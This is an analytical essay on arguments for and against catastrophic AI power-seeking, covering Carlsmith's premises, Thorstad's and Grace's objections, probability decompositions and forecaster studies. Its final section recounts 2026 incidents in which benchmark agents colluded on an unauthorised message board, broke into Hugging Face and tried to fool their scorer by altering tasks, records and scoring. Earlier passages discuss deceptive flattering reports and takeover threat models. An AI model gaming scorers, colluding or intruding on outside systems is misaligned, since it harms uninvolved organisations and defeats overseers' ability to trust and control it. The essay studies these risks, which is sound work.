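3. It persists from one situation to the next, so that the AI finishes what it starts.
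4. If the plan needs many copies of the AI, they all want the same outcome.
5. The AI expects to do better by acting against people than by complying.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025) examines most of these conditions, beginning with agency. The AI has to make plans and choose between them, and its behaviour has to come from that planning. A language model might be able to plan without its output being the result of a plan. The AI also has to carry out its plan without drifting to other priorities, and the plans it considers have to include "going rogue", Carlsmith's term for seeking power in ways its developers did not intend.

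His conditions on motivation are that the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it cares about them over a long enough period. If a model has ten minutes to finish a coding task, hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but the model may not have time. The period required depends on how fast the AI can gain power and use it.

Carlsmith spends most of the essay on the last of the five properties, which he thinks people often neglect and says he left too vague in his earlier work. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He compares such an AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would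 be to get caught, and how happy she is with her current life.

Carlsmith draws this as a diagram, but a simple formula captures much of it. If *p* is the chance of success, the employee gains from the theft when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*,

where *A* is the value of the prize (ambition), *I* is her dislike of what she must do to get it (inhibition), *F* is the cost of failure, and *S* is the value of carrying on as normal (satisfaction). Suppose, in invented units, that *A* is 10, *I* is 4, *F* is 20 and *S* is 3. At even odds the theft is worth −7, so she stays honest. She would need a better than 88% chance of success to change her mind. If she disliked stealing twice as much, she wouldn't do it even if success were certain.

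An experiment that finds an unintended goal in an AI gives some information about *A*, but usually much less about the other quantities, such as *p*, which depends on what the AI could do against resistance. Developers can influence most of these quantities. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

The condition on copies is easy to overlook because copies of one model have the same parameters, but their goals could still conflict. They could each want long-term power for themselves alone, which would make them rivals, as clones of a ruthless egoist would be. A study of a single copy therefore can't show that many copies would cooperate, which is what Karnofsky assumes.

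### Instrumental convergence as an argument

People often treat instrumental convergence as a single fact about intelligent agents. It is easier to assess as a series of claims about a particular AI:

1. The AI has a goal that concerns outcomes in the world.
2. More power would make it more likely to achieve that goal.
3. The AI therefore seeks power.
4. It seeks so much power that, if it succeeds, humanity permanently loses control.

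There is a good case for the second claim. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing. The claim has exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to do nothing. An AI could also have reason to pursue some of the usual intermediate goals but not others. Peter Salib has argued that an AI might avoid improving itself, because it might not be able to control the goals of its improved successor.

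Bales and colleagues also report Ben Goertzel's broader objection that even if power is useful for most possible goals, safety depends on the goals future systems actually have, and that human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain those goals. The same point counts against some sceptics, such as Dmitri Gallow. He reached partly negative conclusions about instrumental convergence, but he assumed that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and no developer trains an AI that way.

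### Thorstad's objection

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this does much to support the argument. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals doesn't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Even an agent that pursues power may want only a modest amount, as most people do when they ask to be paid every month.

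The argument for catastrophe depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that proponents often reach this claim through an ambiguity in the word "misaligned". An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow governments to make people drink more of it.

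Misalignment would have to be much more serious to lead to catastrophe, and Thorstad describes two ways this could happen. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI cares far too little about people losing control. In rapid swamping, the AI cares so much about something else that a realistic amount of that thing would outweigh the loss of control. He finds no evidence of either in the standard examples of training gone wrong, such as a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

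He then turns to mathematical attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power. *Threat Model Literature Review* had counted this work among the strengths of Carlsmith's report. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. It concerns agents that keep their options open. In a much simplified version, an agent can shut down, or it can enter a room and stay in whichever of two places it likes better. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, and a place in the room has the highest value in the other four. Most assignments therefore favour staying on, and the majority grows as the room offers more options.

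Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the best outcome lies in Dreamland in eight out of ten assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland, and developers would have an easy way to make them safe. Defenders could answer that a sophisticated agent would see all the ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but accepting it means giving up the assumption that the number of options predicts what an agent will choose.

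The theorem also describes what happens when an agent's values are shuffled, whereas a real agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street more than robbing her. If somebody listed dozens of crimes he might commit against her instead, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues offer the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others only as a conjecture.

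### How far the replies succeed

Carlsmith's essay, which appeared more than a year before Thorstad's paper, contains the most useful reply. Suppose an AI could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. It would hardly need to consider the consequences of failure, because *p* would be close to 1. If it disliked one method, it could probably find another that it didn't mind, so *I* would be small. The formula then reduces to *A* > *S*, and the AI only has to see some advantage in having taken over. That requires only a very weak form of instrumental convergence.

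This reply assumes that the AI has an enormous advantage over everyone else, which is a claim about means. Carlsmith thinks it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could have such an advantage, especially if AI advances very quickly, but he also thinks people may well be able to prevent it. The reply also works better against some scruples than others. An AI that refuses to lie can look for a plan that involves no lying, but one that objects to people losing control of their future can't avoid the problem by changing methods, because every takeover has that result. Its *A* would be low or negative however easy the takeover was. So Thorstad's question about how much the AI cares about people's control still needs an answer.

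One could also fairly reply that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which covers a wide range of agents, is stronger than the argument needs, since Carlsmith's own premise, as Thorstad quotes it, is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people. But anyone who relies on this weaker premise can't appeal to a general thesis about nearly all goals, and has to explain which goals are dangerous and why training would produce them. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* likewise concludes that the strength of the thesis depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are.

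Some proponents argue that a small error would have large effects once a very capable system acted on it. Bales and colleagues compare this to the story of King Midas, whose wish came true in a way he hadn't foreseen. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued that human values are fragile. If a designer left out only the human dislike of boredom, the AI's ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

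Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answers that leaving something out entirely is an unusual error. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. She expects a system that learns values from many examples to make similarly small errors, and she can't think of a slight change to human values that would be disastrous. She makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goal, since its real goal could be almost anything. The green tea example is therefore a good answer to people who expect disaster from any imperfection, but not to people who expect this kind of deception.

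Thorstad's evidence that language models would be more sensible is also limited. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This answer counts against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally, but it shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan more than it shows what the model would do as an agent. The same model gave people harmful advice after fine-tuning on insecure code, and there is no reason to think the fine-tuning had removed its ability to recognise harm.

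### Useful goals and deadly goals

Grace suspects that arguments for catastrophe use two notions of goal-directedness. Companies have good reasons to build systems that steer towards useful outcomes, which supports the claim that AI will have goals. The claim that those goals would be deadly relies on a much stronger notion, in which the AI judges everything by one consistent standard and takes every effective opportunity to get more of what it wants.

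She imagines a range of systems that starts with a thermostat. A cleverer system might also open and close the windows. The system at the far end keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. She places what she calls weak pseudo-agents somewhere in between. For example, a robot could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of rules of the form "if this, then do that". It wouldn't look for strange new ways to get a tidy house, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded.

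That robot has a goal in the behavioural sense. An experiment could find an unintended goal of this kind in an AI without providing any evidence that the AI would search for ways to defeat the people in its way. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports a similar doubt. Shah thought that many arguments for AI risk describe a system as an objective combined with a model of the world, and that future systems probably wouldn't fit that description well.

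Grace adds that if single-minded systems are as dangerous as proponents claim, companies have a reason to avoid building them. Even smaller accidents would be expensive, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She expects companies to settle for systems that are goal-directed enough to be useful without causing too many costly side effects. Those systems could still be more goal-directed than is good for society, because some of the side effects would fall on people outside the company.

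Some of this is now out of date, because Grace imagined an economy in which people mostly wanted systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output. Companies now compete to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Carlsmith argues that developers want planning, persistence and concern for results in an AI that can run a science experiment or a company, and that today's agents already have these traits to some degree.

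He is less sure that AIs will have long time horizons. Some useful jobs require a long view, such as helping a company grow over the next five years. But many take only a short time, and he sees no strong commercial case for AI that cares about the future without limit. Such concern could still arise by accident, for example if an AI understood "harmlessness" as preventing harm even in the distant future. Grace's objection therefore now has more force against the claim that AI agents will plan for decades than against the claim that they will plan at all.

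### Is a habit of deceiving people enough?

In an online discussion of the DeepMind team's classification, one participant asked why the team's preferred story involved an AI that deceives people as part of a plan to gain power. Developers who train a model on people's ratings sometimes reward it for misleading its raters. Training could therefore make deception a habit, much as people often present themselves in a flattering light without deciding to mislead anyone. The participant thought this habit could lead to disaster without any plan to take over, and that this story should be more probable because it makes fewer assumptions.

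One member of the team, speaking only for themselves, disagreed. They argued that while an AI runs in a data centre that people can switch off, it has to take people into account to carry out an unwanted plan, because people will stop it once they realise what it is doing. They put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1 that an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. Shah similarly said in the AI Impacts interview that if misaligned AI did lead to extinction, it would almost certainly do so through deception.

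Someone else then asked whether deception alone was enough to cause a catastrophe. A language model that wanted to deceive everyone it talked to would deceive a number of people, but without an aim such as taking over the world, its lies wouldn't serve a larger plan, and the danger seemed limited to the deception itself.

The answer was that economic dependence could connect the goals training produces to the harm. Companies will put AI in charge of many large systems because it is profitable, and the AI will then make big changes faster than people can react. If training also rewards the AI for misleading people, nobody may notice how badly things are going. The market could also select for power-seeking that no AI had planned, because AIs that gain influence by deceiving people may earn more, and companies will keep using the ones that earn the most.

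Suppose separate AI systems run a country's grid, waterworks and hospitals, and each has learned to send its managers reassuring reports. None of them locks anyone out, but faults go unreported and build up. When a hard winter exposes the faults, too few people still know how to run the equipment by hand.

This account doesn't need most of the five properties, including agreement between copies. But it requires an explanation of why auditors, customers and competitors would all miss the problem, why so many systems would fail at around the same time, and why people couldn't recover. The relevant evidence is also different. A study showing that a model habitually flatters its users would be quite relevant to the story of dependence, but weak evidence that the model plans to seize power.

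### From taking power to killing people

An AI that has taken control might still leave people alive, but Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives reasons for an AI to kill them if it is completely indifferent to people and wants more resources for some other purpose. It could use the energy in living things, and if it also took the sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have a reason to stop survivors from building a second superintelligence that might compete with it. Soares imagines someone objecting that people haven't killed all the cows, and replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived and that the rest survive because some people like them.

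Paul Christiano replied that the post should have used numbers. He estimated that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Keeping the Earth habitable while it expanded would delay it by closer to a month than a year, a small loss in the long run. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on things such as protecting the environment. So if the AI cared even slightly about what happened to people, whether it wanted to help or harm them, that would outweigh the small gain from using them as raw material.

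He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, but mostly for other reasons. AI systems at war with each other might need to grab resources quickly, because a few days could decide who won. A fairly weak AI might kill people during a takeover because it had no safer way to control them. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

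Soares answered that he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would make long fights over resources unlikely. He said the post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all, and he set aside whether an AI would care a little as a separate question. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He also thinks an AI that did care about "something kinda like humans" might replace us with an improved imitation, which he would count as killing us.

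Soares's argument is plausible within the limits he sets. But complete indifference to people is a strong assumption about what training produces, and Christiano is right that the conclusion is very sensitive to it. A language model learns from a great deal of writing by and about people, so it would be surprising if its goals had no connection with them, though goals that involve people needn't be good for them.

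Christiano's reasons also imply that an account of how an AI takes over has to be consistent with the account of why it kills people. An overwhelming advantage makes a takeover more attractive to an AI, but it also makes it easier to spare people afterwards. A narrow advantage makes the attempt riskier, and more likely to kill many people if the AI tries anyway. Someone who predicts extinction therefore can't assume both an easy takeover and a desperate fight. The whole exchange matters much less for a prediction of disempowerment.

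### A model that wants a high score on one task

Suppose the coding model that would use any trick to fool its checker has the sole goal of getting the highest possible score on its current task. Nothing that happens after the task is scored affects that goal. Training could quite plausibly produce this goal, and the model would clearly be misaligned, but the goal gives it little reason to attempt a takeover.

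| What the route needs | What this model has | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | It cares about a single score | It cares about scores on every task, or about controlling the scoring permanently |
| Long time horizon | The task may end in ten minutes | Tasks last for months or years |
| Persistence | It seeks a high score every time, but drops its plans when the task ends | It has a reason to continue a plan from one task to the next |
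| Agreement between copies | Each copy wants its own score | The copies share one score, or value each other's |
| Better prospects from acting against people | Complying, or cheating quietly, usually earns almost full marks | The task is too hard to do any other way, and defying people is likely to work |

The last row depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the model averages *h* when it stays within its limits. It could instead break into the computer that does the scoring, which would earn it 1 if it succeeded and 0 if people stopped it. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than *h*. A model that normally scores 0.9 would need a better than 90% chance, but on a task so hard that it expects only 0.05, a 6% chance would be enough. The threat of retraining wouldn't discourage a short-sighted model, because retraining would come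 after the score.

Longer tasks could change several rows of the table. If the task is to make a company as profitable as possible over five years, a model whose only goal is its current task has a goal that spans five years. If it were shut down in the second year, it would lose most of its score, and money and influence would help it for the rest of the period. If it delegates work to thousands of copies and the developers score them all on the company's profit, the copies also share a goal. The model is no more malicious than it was in the ten-minute version, and the training method may be the same. It would still need a good chance of defeating the people who tried to stop it, and a reason to fight them rather than run the company well.

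The ten-minute version could also cause harm. If a country relied on millions of copies to inspect its bridges and test its medicines, each copy could make its report look better than the facts justified, even with no plan, no shared goal, and no concern for what happened after it handed the report in.

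## Putting probabilities on the two halves

If a catastrophe needs both a misaligned goal and a route from that goal to mass harm, its probability is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe by this path) = P(origin) × P(mass harm | origin)

The probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI is the product of two probabilities. The first, the origin, is the probability that training gives a capable AI misaligned goals. The second, the route, is the probability that an AI with such goals causes mass harm. Someone who puts the origin at 50% and the route at 20% should put catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10%. Misuse and other paths to mass harm would add to this figure.

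The total can't exceed the smaller of the two factors. Proving one half raises its factor to 100%, which divides the total by the factor's old value. For someone who had put the origin at 50% and the route at 20%, proving the origin would double the total, and proving the route would multiply it by five. New evidence can therefore raise the total most when it concerns the half that the person doubts most.

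### The same split in medical engineering

Engineers who assess medical devices divide risk in much the same way. Their international standard is ISO 14971. Its latest edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), defines a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. The 2007 edition, which the Department of Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009) adopts unchanged, separates the likelihood that a hazardous situation arises from the likelihood that it leads to harm. A software error might cause a drug pump to start delivering a double dose, but the patient comes to no harm if a nurse notices in time.

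The parallel isn't exact, because a misaligned model that nobody has deployed exposes no one to harm. Such a model is more like what the standard calls a systematic fault, an error that stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers it.

The 2007 edition also covers cases in which nobody can estimate the probability, such as software failure and new, poorly understood hazards. If the possible harm is severe, it advises manufacturers to use a reasonable worst case. Sometimes it is convenient to set the probability to one and concentrate on preventing the hazard or limiting the harm. Karnofsky did something similar when he assumed the AIs had a hostile aim and asked only whether they could win. This is a sensible way to plan precautions, but it doesn't produce a forecast, because it leaves out how likely the hostile aim is.

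Some practitioners doubt the split is useful. In the forum thread *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), Dan O'Leary calls the two probabilities "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that the annex describing them creates no requirements. The same caution applies to AI, where there are no records of past catastrophes from which to calculate either probability. The formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for forecasting.

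### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on the argument. It divides the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table is not from the paper.

| Premise | Estimate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power over people would achieve | 65% | Whether such AI will exist |
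| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Whether such AI will exist |
| 3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Origin |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Route |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Route |
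| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | How bad the outcome is |

Multiplying the estimates gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. To fit this into the two-part formula, the first three premises have to go together, since an AI must exist before it can have misaligned goals. They give an origin of about 21%, and the last three give a route of about 25%.

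Carlsmith put the third premise below even odds, although he expected a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build. He thought developers might not need perfection, because training strongly against any power-seeking they could see might remove most of it, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. He was more confident of the fourth because, if dangerous systems look attractive, somebody will probably be careless enough to deploy one. His 40% for the fifth reflects how much worse disempowerment is than $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. People might get the problem under control after that much damage, but he wasn't confident that they would.

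His estimates show how much an answer to each question could change the total. If the third premise were certain, the total would rise from 5% to about 13%. If the fourth and fifth were certain instead, it would rise to about 20%. If all three were certain, it would be about 49%, and almost all the remaining doubt would be about whether anyone builds such AI by 2070.

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about training, about the route to catastrophe, or about how soon such AI would arrive. Treating the first two premises as certain would alone raise the old total to about 10%. He also said in 2021 that his estimate was unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood, and low and high guesses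 for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

### Where the premises don't fit the split

Besides training, the third premise concerns whether an AI would seek power in the situations it actually meets, so it already includes part of the motive. It also depends on how well people monitor the AI and limit what it can do, which is partly a matter of means. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the two halves more clearly. One of its claims is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, which takes misalignment as given. The review notes that its claims are closely related to Carlsmith's premises but not identical.

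The fourth premise could partly belong to origin. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubting it was that smaller failures would act as warning shots, leading people to correct the problem before it became so expensive. Whether a goal survives correction is partly a question about how misaligned goals arise. If the fourth premise counts as origin, proving the origin raises the total to 20% and proving the route raises it only to 13%, the reverse of the earlier result. His numbers therefore can't show which question he doubted more until people agree where this premise belongs.

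The meaning of "misaligned" has a similar effect. If the word covers an AI that slightly overvalues green tea, a misaligned AI is almost certain to arise but very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Restricting the word to goals ambitious enough to require a takeover makes a misaligned AI less likely to arise, but more likely to cause a catastrophe if it does. The combined probability should be the same either way, but two people who use different meanings can't usefully compare their estimates for each half.

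### A sceptic who wouldn't be moved

Imagine a sceptic who thinks there is a 40% chance that training will produce misaligned goals, but only a 1% chance that such goals would lead to mass harm. Her overall probability of mass harm from misaligned goals is therefore 0.4%. If a proponent shows her decisive evidence that training will produce misaligned goals, that probability rises only to 1%. The small increase is reasonable because the evidence doesn't address her main doubt. Decisive evidence that misaligned goals would lead to mass harm would instead have raised it to 40%.

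A group of real forecasters came close to this position. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review his report. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events, mostly a year or two ahead. In May 2023, their median estimates for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three, including the one about origin, and much lower probabilities to the last three.

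| What the calculation treats as certain | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.2% |
| Origin (premise 3) | 13% | 0.4% |
| Route (premises 4 and 5) | 20% | 17% |
| Both | 49% | 29% |

Proof of the route would bring the superforecasters' estimate close to Carlsmith's, but proof of the origin would barely change it. When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, they gave 1%, five times the product in the table. A group's median for all the premises together needn't equal the product of its medians for each one, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

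The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith on the sixth premise. He considers it largely an ethical question whether permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, so he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. He didn't change his estimates much in response to the reviews, partly because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and partly because nobody knows how good superforecasters are at predicting events decades away. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

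Nate Soares, who also reviewed the report, was far more pessimistic. He put the arrival of such AI by 2070 at 85%, the difficulty of alignment at 95%, and the resulting catastrophe at 95%, for a total of about 77%. Proof of both halves would raise his total only to 85%, because he already thinks both are very likely. That is almost as small a change as proof of the origin would make for the sceptic, whose estimates are low.

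### Why the halves are not independent

The formula is correct even when the two halves affect each other, because its second factor is the probability of mass harm *given* misaligned goals. People get that factor wrong when they don't consider what else would probably be true if AI had such goals.

Capability is the most important example. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI is only modestly capable, has a 20% chance of having misaligned goals, and can always be defeated by people. In the other, AI is extremely capable, has a 60% chance of having misaligned goals, and has a 40% chance of causing mass harm if it does. Averaging each probability separately across the two futures gives a 40% chance of misaligned goals and a 20% chance that they lead to mass harm, for a total of 8%. The correct total is half of 60% × 40%, or 12%. Three-quarters of the misaligned AIs are extremely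 capable, so the chance of mass harm given misaligned goals is 30%, rather than 20%.

A more capable model may be less likely to develop misaligned goals, because it may better understand what its developers want, but it could more easily cause a catastrophe if it did develop them. It may also be better at hiding a goal that developers would otherwise have corrected.

Early discovery, by contrast, lowers the total. Suppose the origin has a probability of 40%, and the route would have a probability of 30% if nobody noticed the problem in time. If developers notice half of the cases early and build defences that reduce the route to 2% in those cases, the average for the route is 16% and the total falls from 12% to 6.4%. The imaginary sceptic might also become less worried after learning that she had underestimated the origin. If a frightening accident raised her estimate for the origin from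 40% to 100%, but the public response reduced her estimate for the route from 1% to 0.3%, her total would fall from 0.4% to 0.3%.

This depends on people being able to see the problem. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for a long time after deployment, because openly seeking power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of discovery. The most dangerous cases may therefore be the least likely to prompt defences.

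He also knew that arguments with many premises can mislead. Forecasters may overlook how the truth of earlier premises would change the probability of later ones. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the total. He checked his estimate with a three-premise version: such AI becomes possible (65%), aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). This again gives about 5%. The check doesn't rule out bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises, but it shows he didn't need six steps to reach a low number. He also thought the total was a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, since such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises was false.

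### What happened when the two sides talked

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tried to find out why informed people give such different estimates. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

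The two groups hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public. Here defences lowered the overall estimate, although the release of GPT-4, not proof of misaligned goals, had prompted the attention.

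Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor does the arrival of powerful AI, which both groups thought about 90% likely by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main points on which the groups parted:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction
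- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The second is about origin, though it includes some of the motive, and the third is about means. The fourth affects both halves, because a good response could involve both better training and better defences. So the sceptics in this study were less worried than the other group about both origin and route, whereas the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were more worried than he was about origin.

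The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as a catastrophe, which made catastrophe harder to reach. An AI could take permanent control of a large and prosperous human population without meeting that definition. But the difficulty of killing the last few survivors doesn't explain the whole disagreement. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

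The participants and researchers also looked for test questions whose answers would be known by 2030. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising. They ranked the questions by how much they could expect each answer to change people's estimates, based on both the size of the change and how likely that answer was.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations rather than theory, so such a finding would worry them, and its absence after testing would reassure the concerned group. The question is mainly about means, since a system can have these abilities without a goal that would lead it to use them against people.

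The questions that would most change the concerned group's estimates tended to be about alignment and alignment research, which mostly bear on the origin question. The sceptics' questions tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, which bear on means and motive. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other. Even an impressive study of how training produces unintended goals could therefore change the concerned group's estimates without changing the sceptics'.

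Even the METR question would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. This is partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by likelihood. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later rising to 1%. The study also doesn't show how far several alarming answers together would move the participants, because they didn't forecast that.

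### What a single number hides

Public debate usually involves only one number, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate, quoted in Fortune (2026), of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models "low". He was worried about future systems that might improve themselves and escape human control.

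To see how little a total reveals, take three invented people who all put the risk at exactly 10%:

| | Such AI arrives in time | Origin | Route | Total | Total after proof of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Second person | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Third person | 25% | 80% | 50% | 10% | 12.5% |

The first person mainly doubts that training will go wrong, the second mainly doubts the route from misaligned goals to catastrophe, and the third mainly doubts that such AI will arrive within the decade. The same evidence about training would quadruple the first person's estimate but raise the third's by only a quarter.

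Hubinger's remark that there is not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence suggests that he takes seriously the possibility of misaligned goals arising, but it doesn't include a probability for that step. His total may also cover catastrophes that don't involve misaligned AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths, including people using AI as a weapon, and adds that inside a lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

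Such figures are even harder to compare when they describe different outcomes. Axios sets Hubinger's estimate beside a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher, but it could include disasters that most people would survive, so it doesn't show that he considers extinction more likely than Hubinger does.

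Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave no number but said more about the route to catastrophe. According to Axios, he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and he thinks most people could then die. So he considers disempowerment likely if alignment falls short, but is less sure about mass death. We can't tell from this how likely he thinks developers are to build superintelligence before alignment is good enough.

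## What the 2026 incidents of unauthorized AI actions show about each question

There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate either half of the argument, but three sets of incidents in 2026 provide some evidence from real computer networks. In each, AI agents under test acted against real organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The largest was the July intrusion into Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the Wall Street Journal explainer cited. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and an independent one appeared the same day. For the independent account, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in about 1,300 transcripts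 of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

That was far too much for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the period they studied and supplied the transcripts.

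### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report says that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that were stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

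The agents had worked out early on how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on their transcripts, but didn't have time to check the results carefully. The AI classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

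The agents were wrong to think the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that their actions didn't improve their scores.

These agents mistakenly thought their first trick wouldn't count, and spent days trying others. They considered altering the task, the records of their work and the scoring itself. This is good evidence that they had a goal, which was to look successful to the scorer, rather than only a habit. Locking the file would be a similar test for the coding model that rewrote its own checks.

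But that outcome doesn't explain everything they did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments that could only help the others. In their reasoning, they wrote of helping "peers" or obeying the "collective". OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents in some settings, and these agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. So the 700 attackers may not have shared one goal. Some may have cared mostly about the score, and others about doing what the group asked.

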